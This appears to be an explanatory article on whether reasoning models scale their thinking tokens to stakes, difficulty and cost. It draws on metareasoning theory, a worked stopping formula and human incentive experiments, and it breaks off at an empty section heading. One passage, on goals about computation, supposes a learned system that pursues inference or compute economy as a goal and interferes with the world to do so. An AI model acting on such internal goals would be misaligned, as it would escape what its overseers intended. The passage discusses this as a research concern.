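# Testing whether a model's thinking effort tracks stakes, difficulty and cost

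## What it means for a model to weigh the cost of thinking

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Such models think longer about some problems than others. One might write thirty words of working for a two-digit sum and thirty thousand for a hard proof.

A model might spend extra effort on a proof because it judged the proof worth it, because it keeps going until it reaches a fixed level of confidence, or because it picked up in training a habit of writing at length about anything that looks like a proof. All three would produce the same behavior. Rational metareasoning, a theory of how a reasoner should spend limited thinking, makes the first explanation precise. Under this theory, a reasoner should keep thinking only while the expected benefit of more thinking exceeds its cost.

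### Traces and tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. In a reasoning model, the first part of this output is the reasoning trace, which is made up of reasoning tokens. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually make such a model. They take one that already follows instructions and train it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns reward, and they base the reward on the outcome. In the simplest version of this training, nobody specifies how long a trace should be.

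A reasoning trace ends when the model produces a closing marker or reaches a limit set by the developer or user. At every position, the model can produce either the closing marker or another token, so the length of a trace results from thousands of small chances to stop. The model need not decide at any one moment how long to think.

The number of reasoning tokens is the usual measure of thinking effort because each token takes another pass through the network, so more tokens mean more arithmetic, a longer wait and usually a larger bill. De Sabbata and colleagues treat each token as one computation and set the cost of a trace in direct proportion to its length. This measure doesn't distinguish a trace that goes round in circles from one of the same length that makes progress. A large network also does more arithmetic per token than a small one, so token counts are more reliable for comparing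 traces from one model than traces from different models.

### The value of computation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry quotes a puzzle about the cost of thinking that the statistician Leonard Savage raised in 1967. Someone has to bet money on a remote digit of pi. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know, so it requires the bettor to work out the digit, even if doing so costs more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking, but he suspected, though he could not prove, that any such theory would end in paradox.

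Others were more hopeful. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour itself takes time and effort, and in 1968 he proposed using the expected benefit of looking further to control a chess program's search. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) quotes his later definition of "type II rationality" as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The idea also has roots in decision analysis. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts that Ronald Howard worked out in 1966 how much a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision, and that James Matheson applied the same reasoning to computations two years later.

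Artificial intelligence researchers took up the idea in the 1980s. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defined the expected value of computation as the change in overall utility that a reasoner can expect from some amount of computing. In the simple case, this is the improvement in the result minus the added cost of inference. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald presented the most influential version in their 1991 article "Principles of Metareasoning" and in a book of the same year. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter of the book, describes the ideal procedure, in which a reasoner performs the available computation with the highest value, repeats this until every remaining computation has negative value, and then acts.

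De Sabbata and colleagues write the value of a single step as follows. A reasoner has beliefs b, and on those beliefs each available action a has some expected utility. A computation c would change the beliefs to b′, though the reasoner cannot know in advance exactly how. Then

VOC(c, b) = E[ max U(a′ | b′) − max U(a | b) ] − cost(c)

This is the expected value of the best choice after one more step, minus the value of the best choice now, minus the cost of the step. For a reasoning model, the choice is which answer to give.

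In a made-up example of the formula, a correct answer is worth $10 and a wrong one nothing. If the model stopped now, it would have a 60% chance of being right. Another thousand tokens would cost two cents and raise that chance to 65%. The net gain is 10 × 0.05 − 0.02, or 48 cents, so the model should keep thinking. Later, the chance of being right is 90%, and another thousand tokens would add only a tenth of a percentage point. That improvement is worth one cent but would still cost two, so the model should answer.

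The formula is flawed because it values each step as if it were the last. Suppose a proof needs two lemmas, and neither is useful without the other. The first lemma alone brings no gain, so the rule stops, even though the pair might have been well worth the cost. Hay and colleagues note that the one-step rule tends to stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They also prove that the rule never continues when the best possible policy would stop. The full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids the problem by counting the benefit of a computation followed by the best possible continuation, and subtracting the cost of the whole sequence.

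The flaw matters a good deal for reasoning models. A single token hardly ever changes an answer, so applying the one-step rule token by token would end nearly every trace at its first word. A step has to be larger, such as a paragraph of working or a block of a thousand tokens, and even then the rule will undervalue long arguments that affect the answer only at the end. The rule can still be useful. Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) showed that the one-step assumption fails in general, but their Othello program, which relied on it, soundly beat a conventional search program that judged positions by the same formula, while examining significantly fewer positions.

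The theory also limits how much thinking a problem can justify. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy takes, on average, no more steps than the value of perfect information (what it would be worth to learn the truth at once) divided by the cost of a step. In the example above, certainty would raise the expected value from $6 to $10, so at two cents a step the average can be at most 200 steps. A single case can run longer. Hay and colleagues describe a simple problem in which the evidence can keep cancelling out, so the best policy occasionally continues for an arbitrarily large number of steps, though the probability of this falls exponentially as the number grows. One very long trace on a minor question is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores cost, and the average over many similar questions is much more informative.

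*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) uses Russell and Wefald's balance of benefit and cost to design agents that operate graphical computer interfaces. It applies the balance to the model's use of tools and checking of results as well as its reasoning, since all of these add delay.

### Stakes, difficulty and cost

Three quantities enter the calculation, and everyday talk of a problem that "deserves more thought" runs them together.

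Stakes are how much more a correct answer is worth than a wrong one, which is $10 in the worked example. They depend on how the answer will be used, so the same calculation can have low stakes in a homework exercise and high stakes when it determines a drug dose.

Difficulty is how slowly a given solver's chance of solving a given problem rises as it thinks longer. Plotting that chance against the amount of thinking gives a gain curve, which rises right away on an easy problem and slowly on a hard one. Difficulty in this sense depends on both the solver and the problem. A proof that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one, and a problem that people find hard may not be hard for either model.

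The cost of thinking is what one more unit of thinking uses up, in money, time, or budget that other problems could have used.

Eric Horvitz had separated these factors by 1987. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz observed that the time a system needs varies with the complexity of the problem, while the cost of delay varies with the stakes and urgency of the decision. Stakes and cost can therefore move together. Horvitz and colleagues give the case of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing, where a program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and nobody treats her, she risks cardiac arrest. If she is not, a ventilator may mean a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia. The program can refine its estimate of the probability of respiratory failure by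 computing for longer, but if she does need the ventilator, treatment does less good the later it starts. The gravity of the case thus raises both the value of a right answer and the cost of each second of thought, and the theory does not determine in general which effect is larger.

The same case shows that high stakes alone do not justify more thinking. Treatment is the better choice above some probability of respiratory failure. If the program's estimate is so far above that threshold that more computing could not bring it below, continuing has no value, even with a life at stake. Liu's summary lists this as one of two reasons to stop. The other is that the loss from taking more time exceeds the gain.

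Stakes and the cost of thinking are easier to separate in an experiment on a reasoning model than in a hospital. Generating a thousand tokens takes the same computing time whether the answer is worth a dollar or a million, so a researcher can raise the stakes without changing the cost of thinking, provided the prompt does not also suggest urgency.

### Weighing on the spot and weighing in advance

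Deciding whether to think further is itself thinking, and it takes time. For this reason, Russell and Subramanian judge full metalevel rationality, in which a system finds the best course of deliberation for each decision, to be seldom useful; the problem of how to think is often harder than the original problem. They propose a different standard, bounded optimality, which a system meets if it runs the best program for its machine and environment. Such a program need not weigh the cost of thinking while it runs. If all the problems it will meet have similar stakes and costs, a fixed rule of thumb may be the best program.

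This possibility makes a trained model's behaviour hard to interpret. Training might produce a network that performs cost-benefit weighing, which here means setting its effort by comparing expected benefit with cost in the case at hand, so that the effort shifts when either changes. Or training might do the balancing itself and leave a trained-in trade-off, a fixed policy that suits the rewards and costs of training and does not adjust when they change. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, draw a related line between meta-reasoning, which allocates effort within a task, and meta-learning, which uses experience across tasks to improve how a system learns. Economics has a similar ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Milton Friedman's "as if" method, under which an economist may model people as maximising utility without supposing that they carry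 out the calculation. That is often good enough for predicting behaviour in familiar conditions, but it is less helpful for predicting what a model will do when the cost of thinking doubles.

### Goals about computation and goals about the world

The question also matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A network trained only to predict text or answer questions might still come to economise on its own computation. That would be a goal about its internal processing, and it need not involve any goal about the outside world. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, and singles out learned optimisers whose objectives extend to the real world as especially worrying. The forum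 post *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, by the pseudonymous writer porby, comes closer to the distinction between internal and external goals. It describes systems with no unconditional preferences about the state of the world, whose preferences concern only how they turn inputs into outputs, and names predictive models as the leading candidates. Such a system could harmlessly favour using less computation, but a preference about internal processing can also give a system reason to act on the outside world. In the discussion below the post, porby contrasts an agent that performs Bayesian inference (the updating of probabilities on evidence) with one that has performing it as a goal. The second might try to maximise the amount of inference it does, with no natural limit on the resources it would take. Likewise, a system that valued using less computation for its own sake could have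 reason to interfere with the world to achieve it.

On another view, a model can economise on thinking without having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but isn't trying to do anything. Plants, in their account, mostly carry out heuristics that evolution selected. A network that writes little about sums and a lot about proofs may likewise be following a habit. Its trace lengths on familiar problems cannot refute that reading, because a habit and a goal would produce the same lengths. They can produce different behaviour when conditions change. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Only a maze with blue doors and other red objects reveals whether it learned to seek doors or red things. The equivalent test for thinking effort is to change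 the price per token or the value of the answer. Even if the model's effort then moved in the right direction, that would not settle the question for Hubinger and colleagues, who hold that whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs internally and not on its behaviour.

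## What each explanation predicts when stakes, difficulty or cost change

A model that weighs the cost of thinking should think longer when the answer is worth more and stop sooner when tokens cost more. The size of each change depends on the gain curve. One simple curve is enough to quantify this prediction and compare it with those of the rival explanations.

### The best stopping point on a simple curve

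Suppose the chance of a correct answer after t tokens of thinking is

p(t) = 1 − (1 − p₀)e^(−kt)

where p₀ is the chance of being right with no thinking at all and k measures how fast thinking pays off. Each token removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of error. With k = 0.001, that chance halves about every 693 tokens. A smaller k means a harder problem.

If a correct answer is worth V, a wrong one is worth nothing and each token costs c, then thinking for t tokens and answering is worth V·p(t) − ct on average. The next token adds V(1 − p₀)k·e^(−kt), an amount that shrinks as the trace grows, and it costs c. Thinking should stop when the two are equal, which happens at

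t* = (1/k) ln[V(1 − p₀)k / c]

If the logarithm is negative, even the first token costs more than it brings, and the best trace has length zero.

With V = 100 cents, p₀ = 0.2, k = 0.001 and c = 0.01 cents, the best trace is 2,079 tokens long and its answer has a 90% chance of being right. A hundred tokens cost one cent and a percentage point of accuracy is worth one cent, so thinking should stop once another hundred tokens would add less than one point. Doubling V halves that threshold and lengthens the trace to 2,773 tokens, while doubling c doubles the threshold and shortens the trace to 1,386. Doubling both leaves the length unchanged, because the formula depends on V and c only through their ratio.

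These responses are modest because they are logarithmic. Each doubling of the stakes adds 693 tokens, so the stakes would have to rise eightfold to double the length of the baseline trace.

*Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a customer who buys reasoning tokens from a provider. It uses a curve of the same form, but with a ceiling that can lie below certainty. The cost per token is the price plus the customer's cost of waiting, and the paper derives the same stopping formula. It also fits the curve to two small open-weight models on five benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, the rate k was about 0.0027 on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and about 0.0001 on the AIME mathematics competition. These are averages over many questions, and the curve for a single problem may be quite different.

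Their model also shows why the length of a trace alone is poor evidence about weighing. The provider sets a default thinking length based on its own values and costs, and the customer can override it at some inconvenience. In their main numerical example, the provider's best default was longer than the customer's best choice on all five benchmarks. A trace that is too long for the customer may therefore be the right length for the provider. Outsiders seldom know which V and c a model might be using, but they can still predict whether the trace should get longer or shorter when one of them changes.

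### Why effort rises with difficulty and then falls

With V and c at their baseline values, the best length is 1,386 tokens for a fairly easy problem (k = 0.002), 2,079 at k = 0.001 and 2,773 at k = 0.0005. It peaks near 2,943 tokens, at k of about 0.00034, then falls steeply to zero at k = 0.000125. At k = 0.0001, the first hundred tokens would cost one cent but raise the chance of success by only 0.8 of a percentage point, which is worth 0.8 cents, so the solver should give its best guess at once.

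Difficulty has two opposing effects on the value of further thinking. A harder problem leaves more doubt after any given amount of thinking, so there is more to gain by continuing, but each additional token removes less of that doubt. The first effect is larger on moderately hard problems, and the second is larger on very hard ones.

Stakes also matter more on harder problems. Doubling V adds 693 tokens at k = 0.001 and 1,386 at k = 0.0005. At k = 0.0001, it makes a problem that wasn't worth attempting worth 4,700 tokens, the longest trace so far. The fitted values for Qwen3-8B from Gundogan and colleagues show an even sharper contrast. At the baseline V and c, the formula allots about 1,090 tokens to a GSM8K question and none to an AIME 2024 question. If c falls to a tenth of its baseline, the GSM8K question gets about 1,950 tokens and the AIME question about 18,400.

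Psychologists predict something similar for people. According to Jack Brehm's motivational intensity theory, which the review *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* describes, people put in more effort as a task gets harder, until success becomes impossible or is no longer worth the effort. Their effort then drops sharply.

Some models' effort also rises and then falls as problems get harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models of early 2025 puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi. Traces lengthened as the puzzles grew, then shortened near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models were well below their token limits. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested later models on mathematics problems, most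 of them unsolved. On failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on problems that people had already solved and 73,900 on those whose solution would be a major breakthrough. Kimi K2.6's average rose slightly, from 60,900 to 64,100. Wang and colleagues consider the simplest interpretation to be that some models give up on individual lines of reasoning sooner when problems are very hard. Neither experiment varied the value of an answer or the price of a token, so the shorter traces could reflect either a calculation that the problem was not worth the effort or a learned habit of giving up.

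### The same numbers under the rival explanations

Under a confidence threshold rule, the solver keeps thinking until its confidence reaches a fixed level. If that level is 0.9 and the solver's confidence always equals its true chance of being right, it thinks for 2,079 tokens at baseline, the same length that cost-benefit weighing gives.

Under weighing, the chance of being right at the stopping point is 1 − c/(Vk), or 0.9 at baseline, and does not depend on the starting chance p₀. The two explanations therefore predict the same length for every problem with this k that starts below 90%. An experiment that compares familiar questions with unfamiliar ones could fail to distinguish the two explanations.

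The difference appears when k changes. The threshold rule gives 4,159 tokens at k = 0.0005 and 20,794 at k = 0.0001. The 20,794-token trace costs 208 cents and raises the expected value of the answer by 70. Changing V or c does not affect the rule.

In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) prove that on some stopping problems the best policy can earn arbitrarily many times the reward of the best fixed threshold, even when the solver knows its exact chance of being right. This is because a threshold depends only on the answer available now, while the right decision also depends on what more thinking would bring. The simple curve gives an example. In an equal mix of problems with k = 0.001 and k = 0.0001, both kinds start at a confidence of 0.2, so a threshold rule must work on both or on neither. Weighing earns an average of 44.6 cents per problem, while the best single threshold,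 0.45, earns 24.4.

A trained-in trade-off is harder to tell from weighing. At baseline, weighing means stopping when another hundred tokens would add less than one percentage point. Training with these stakes and costs could give a network the same stopping rule, but fixed. It would use 2,079, 2,773 and zero tokens on the three problems, the same as a network that weighs, but it would still use 2,079 on the first problem after the stakes doubled.

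Ehab and colleagues deliberately built something close to this. Their system adds a small stopping policy to an existing reasoning model and trains the policy to maximise accuracy minus a penalty, λ, for each token. The user sets the trade-off by choosing λ, which is c/V in the notation used here. For one model, they trained policies at eight values of λ, from zero to 0.0001. The highest value is the ratio in the worked example. Each policy can respond to the progress of a trace, but it was trained with only one penalty. De Sabbata and colleagues also trained with a fixed penalty per token, and this widened the gap in length between traces on easy and hard questions.

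A fixed hurdle loses little when conditions change a little. If V doubles and the trace stays at 2,079 tokens, the expected net value is 159.2 cents, against 162.3 for the best length. Training in which the stakes vary only twofold would therefore reward a network very little for learning to adjust. If cost rises tenfold, however, the best length drops to zero, and a network that still used 2,079 tokens would lose 118 cents on each question, whereas an immediate guess would gain 20.

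No single formula describes a cue-based rule, because its predictions depend on which surface features it uses. A network might write 1,000 tokens on anything that looks like arithmetic, 3,000 on anything that looks like a proof, and 1,000 more when the prompt calls the question important. It would then write a long trace for an easy problem in intimidating notation and a short one for a trick question in plain words. With suitable cues, such a rule could produce the same results as any of the other explanations on familiar material.

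| Change | Cost-benefit weighing | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | Trained-in trade-off | Cue-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2,079 | 2,079 | 2,079 | Depends on appearance |
| Stakes doubled | 2,773 | 2,079 | 2,079 | Longer if the wording stresses importance |
| Cost doubled | 1,386 | 2,079 | 2,079 | Shorter if the wording suggests haste or thrift |
| Stakes and cost both doubled | 2,079 | 2,079 | 2,079 | Depends on which cue is stronger |
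| Harder problem (k = 0.0005) | 2,773 | 4,159 | 2,773 | Longer only if it looks harder |
| Very hard problem (k = 0.0001) | 0 | 20,794 | 0 | Depends on appearance |
| Very hard problem, stakes doubled | 4,700 | 20,794 | 0 | Longer if the wording stresses importance |

### Why length that follows difficulty settles little

In the table, all four explanations allow a longer trace on the harder problem than on the baseline. Finding that a model thinks longer on harder problems therefore doesn't rule out any of them.

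*Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that checks a model's certainty about its answer every thousand tokens, without estimating what the answer is worth. The model typically reaches stable certainty on simple problems within the first few thousand tokens and stops there, while it continues for longer on harder ones. Psychologists have long used the same idea in what *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* calls discrepancy reduction models. In these models, a person sets a desired level of knowledge or confidence and works until reaching it, so harder items take longer.

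*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes registering difficulty, which means behaving differently on easy and hard problems, from allocating effort once difficulty has appeared. A correlation between difficulty and length doesn't separate the two. Whether difficulty is a reason to continue or to stop can depend on how promising the next step looks. Two systems could therefore rank problems in the same order by time spent, yet have quite different policies for when to persist.

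A fall in effort on the hardest problems is somewhat more informative, because under a pure threshold rule with accurate confidence, traces would keep getting longer as problems got harder. Even so, the fall cannot distinguish weighing from a trained-in trade-off, because a network might have learned to answer quickly when a problem looks impossible. Overconfidence could also end a trace early. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, certainty kept rising towards 1.0 after accuracy had levelled off, so a threshold rule can stop on a wrong answer that the model has become certain of.

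### When thinking is free

Suppose c is zero. On the simple curve, every further token helps a little, so a perfect weigher thinks until it reaches its token limit, whether the answer is worth a cent or a million dollars. A researcher who tells a model that a question is extremely important, but gives it no reason to save tokens, should not expect weighing to change how long the model thinks.

A tight token limit can hide the effect of stakes even when thinking has a price. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the baseline problem and the same problem at double stakes both produce traces of exactly 2,000 tokens. A flat gain curve also hides the effect, because higher stakes can't justify a longer trace if more thinking doesn't improve accuracy. For example, *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports that one model's accuracy on GSM8K and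 the MATH-500 benchmark was essentially the same at every thinking budget from 256 tokens up.

In practice, thinking is more often cheap than free. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) puts current prices between a few cents and tens of dollars per million tokens, below the $100 in the worked example. At $10 per million, the optimal amount of thinking on the baseline problem is 4,382 tokens, which gives a 99% chance of success. Doubling the stakes still adds 693 tokens, but that is now an increase of only 16%, and it raises accuracy by half a percentage point. In a small sample, ordinary variation between traces could easily hide the increase in tokens.

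It is also hard to know what cost, if any, a network has learned to assign to its own tokens. Wang and colleagues found hints of time pressure in traces from DeepSeek V4 Pro, although neither the problem nor the instructions mentioned a time limit. A model that still assumes some cost from its training could respond to stakes even when the prompt gives no price. A cue-based rule triggered by the word "important" could produce the same response. Varying an explicit price along with the stakes would distinguish the two explanations better, since weighing stakes against cost predicts no change in effort when both double.

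### Other gain curves

The exponential curve is only an illustration, chosen because it gives a formula. It implies that the first token is the most useful, which is often false. When Nguyen and colleagues capped the number of tokens a model could generate, accuracy stayed near zero below the length a solution needs, rose sharply around that length and then levelled off. An S-shaped curve predicted held-out measurements better than curves that flatten from the start. *DART* (2025) reports the same shape on MATH-500, with a different sufficient length for each problem.

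On an S-shaped curve, the return on the first few hundred tokens is a poor guide to whether to begin, so a weigher has to compare answering at once with thinking past the steep part. As a problem gets harder, the best length can therefore drop from thousands of tokens straight to zero. Son and Sethi show in *Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning* that the best way for people to divide study time also depends critically on the shape of the learning curve, and on time pressure. The items a person knows least should get the most time if the curve flattens from the start, but not necessarily otherwise.

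Stakes have a different effect when a problem is solved by sudden insight. Suppose a problem needs exactly 5,000 tokens, and thinking for fewer leaves the chance of a correct answer at its initial 20%. Certainty is worth 80 cents more than a guess and the tokens cost 50 cents, so a weigher should spend them. If the stakes double, it should still spend exactly 5,000. A problem that needs 10,000 tokens costs 100 cents, so it is worth attempting only at the doubled stakes. Stakes then affect which problems get any thinking, but not how much each of those problems gets. This agrees with motivational intensity theory, in which the importance of success only sets the maximum effort a person will make, unless they cannot tell how difficult the task is.

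There is a similar exception here, because the exponential curve can also describe an insight that arrives at a random moment, with the same chance k at every token. If the solver recognises the insight when it comes, continuing is equally worthwhile at every token until then. At baseline values, each token costs a hundredth of a cent and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning 100 cents, so the solver should continue until the answer arrives, and doubling V would not change the length. If the solver is unsure of k, however, a long stretch without progress is evidence that the problem is very hard, and higher stakes then justify waiting longer before giving up. The extra tokens would appear mostly on problems where the insight comes late or never, so averaging over all traces would dilute the effect.

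Accuracy may also fall when thinking goes on too long. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) repeatedly prompted a model to keep thinking. The model's accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then dropped to 70.3% at 15,980. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) used a similar method and found that accuracy peaked at around 1,500 tokens on easy problems but kept rising until about 8,000 on the hardest. If accuracy peaks like this, a model that weighs the benefit of more thinking against its cost should stop no later than the peak, even if tokens are free. Higher stakes would bring it closer to the peak but not past it.

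It is less clear how often this happens without such prompting. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) point out in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that many accuracy curves average over the traces still running at each length. Easy problems finish early, so accuracy among the rest can fall even though no individual answer gets worse. They took 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter model already had a correct answer and ran four continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points. In all six models they examined, the declines in such curves came from the changing mix of problems. Their result doesn't cover cases where a researcher makes a model continue after it has tried to finish. For traces left to run on their own, it suggests that the gain curve usually levels off, and that the peak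 at which a model should stop even if compute were free matters mainly on a small number of problems.

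## What experiments on people have found

Psychologists and economists have tested these predictions on people, and experiments on models borrow many of their designs. Experiments on people usually measure effort by response time, much as experiments on models count reasoning tokens. Like token counts, response time is an imperfect measure of useful thought, because it includes time spent reading the question and hesitating. An experiment on stakes therefore needs to measure how much the answers improve, and ideally test whether more thinking could have improved them at all.

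### A month's income for a right answer

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested a hundredfold increase in stakes with 1,236 students in Nairobi, using questions that people often get wrong. Each student answered two questions with no bonus, then two of another kind with a bonus for a correct answer. The bonus was either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30), a standard laboratory payment, or 13,000 shillings ($130), more than the median student earned in a month. The researchers randomly chose which sessions offered the larger bonus, so the two bonuses can be compared fairly. The comparison with no bonus is weaker, because the unpaid questions always came first.

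The questions covered four well-known errors:

- The Cognitive Reflection Test uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5, but many people answer 10.
- Base-rate neglect means ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test for it.
- In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds.
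- Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate.

The base-rate and Wason problems each came in an abstract version and a more intuitive one.

| Task | Seconds per question, standard bonus | Extra seconds, very high bonus | Correct, standard bonus | Change in percentage points, very high bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | +56 | 38% | +10 |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 | +142 | 11% | −3 |
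| Base rates, intuitive | 369 | +191 | 25% | +8 |
| Wason, abstract | 175 | +52 | 19% | −5 |
| Wason, intuitive | 106 | +29 | 59% | +3 |
| Anchoring | 98 | +24 | Not applicable | Pull of the anchor unchanged |

Response times were almost the same with no bonus and with the standard bonus. The very high bonus raised them by 39%, or about 72 seconds per question. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. A panel of 68 researchers and students had predicted larger improvements in performance, of about 25% with the standard bonus and another 25% with the very high one.

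A nearly flat gain curve, meaning that extra thinking barely improves accuracy, would explain most of this. At each bonus level, people who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to answer it correctly. Enke and colleagues conclude that solving such problems depends less on effort than on finding the right way to look at them. The Cognitive Reflection Test is an exception because its tempting wrong answers are easy to disprove by checking.

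The extra time may still have been worthwhile. Only one of each student's two paid questions counted, so a percentage point of accuracy was worth 65 shillings at the very high bonus and 0.65 at the standard one. Assuming 160 working hours a month, the median monthly income of 12,000 shillings comes to about 75 shillings an hour. If the extra minute caused the extra percentage point, it earned about 50 minutes' income at the very high bonus and half a minute's income at the standard one. A student who knew these figures and weighed the money against the time would have stayed on the question for much longer than another 72 seconds at the very high bonus. On the simple curve used earlier for models, a hundredfold rise in stakes lengthens the baseline trace from 2,079 tokens to 6,685.

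The students could not know their gain curves, and many may have thought they were already right. Enke and colleagues list the effort of thinking, overconfidence and a belief that more thinking would not help as possible reasons for the modest increase, but their data cannot distinguish between these. They see their results as evidence against theories that explain biases as an economical use of limited thought, such as a model of anchoring in which higher incentives reduce the anchor's effect. The results contradict that prediction but not cost-benefit weighing in general, because someone who weighs costs and benefits but has a nearly flat gain curve would make much the same errors at any stakes.

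### Slower responses without better ones

When people respond more slowly at higher stakes, they may not be spending the extra time deciding. In *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, Algermissen and den Ouden studied people's tendency to act when they might win something and hold back when they might lose something, even when the opposite is correct. The 55 participants learned by trial and error whether to press a button for each of several cues. Some cues offered a chance to win points, and others carried a risk of losing them. On half the trials, a red circle around the cue meant that five times as many points were at stake.

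The researchers had preregistered two opposing predictions, that higher stakes might strengthen the bias or that they might motivate people to control it. Participants responded more slowly when the stakes were high, especially when the bias pulled them towards the wrong response, but their accuracy and the size of the bias did not change. Accuracy could have improved, since the bias led to more errors on half the cues.

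Algermissen and den Ouden then fitted a model that divides response time into time spent deciding and time spent on everything else, such as seeing the cue and moving a finger. People who are being careful normally wait for more evidence before they respond, but high stakes did not have this effect. In the best-fitting model, the delay came from the time spent on everything other than deciding. The researchers suggest that participants may have exerted more control but used it badly, or that the prospect of a large reward interrupted what they were doing, as happens in rodents.

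### When planning pays and when it does not

Another design raises the stakes in two similar tasks, only one of which rewards extra thought. Both are versions of the two-step task. In the original, a player chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. On the planet, the player chooses one of two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure change slowly.

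A player who relies on habit repeats whatever choice last led to treasure, whereas one who plans considers where each ship usually goes. Suppose a ship flies to its less usual planet and the player finds treasure there. A player relying on habit will tend to take the same ship again, but one who plans will tend to take the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. Researchers can therefore estimate from the choices alone how much someone plans, on a scale from 0 (pure habit) to 1 (pure planning).

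In the original task, planning earns no more than habit. Among 197 players, the correlation between planning and reward was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) introduced a new version in which each ship always flies to the same planet and the amount of treasure there varies. Players start with one of two pairs of ships, and planning lets them apply what they learned with one pair to the other. In this version, the correlation was 0.55 among 184 players. Both correlations are reported in the same researchers' later review, *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018).

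In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017), the same researchers varied the stakes in both versions of the task. A cue at the start of each trial showed whether rewards would be normal or five times as large. In the version where planning earned more reward, the median planning score rose from 0.65 to 0.87 when the stakes were high. In the original version, the median rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the upper quartile fell from 0.83 to 0.66 and the average change was close to zero. In both versions, players chose their highest-valued options more consistently when the stakes were high, so they had noticed the difference in stakes.

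If people had followed a cue-based rule of planning more whenever the rewards are large, they would have planned more in both versions, so the experiment is good evidence against that rule. It is weaker evidence against other learned rules, because the versions differ in more than the payoff from planning. Only one has unpredictable flights, and different people played each version.

The team's next experiment, reported in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2018), varied how much planning a choice required and kept the rewards the same. Some trials began with a choice of spaceship. Others began with a choice of space station, which determined the ships on offer, so players had to plan a step further ahead to reach the same treasure. The 98 players relied more on habit when planning was more complex, as the theory predicts. But they had only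 two seconds for each choice, so some may have relied on habit because they lacked the time to plan the longer route, not only because they were unwilling to.

### Planning one click at a time

Four experiments made planning easier to observe by turning each step into a mouse click. In the basic game, participants moved a spider through a web in which every point hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10. Clicking on a point revealed its value but caused a three-second delay, and participants could stop looking and choose a route at any time. Because the options and the delay for each click were explicit, researchers could calculate the best policy for where to look and when to stop.

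Participants did fairly well by this standard. On average, they earned 0.92 points less per trial than the best policy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have. Like the best policy, they tended to stop when one route was well ahead of the next best, but the size of the lead influenced them much less than it should have. They also changed the order in which they looked when the largest gains and losses moved to the beginning or end of the routes.

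They also followed the order of travel more often than the theory predicted. When they could click anywhere and every point was equally uncertain, 92% of their clicks followed that order, compared with 76% for the best policy. This did little harm to their results, because a policy restricted to looking forwards did almost as well as the best one. The experiments show that people adapt their thinking to where it is useful. They provide less evidence about how people adapt when thinking takes longer, because every click had the same delay.

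### Thinking time in online chess

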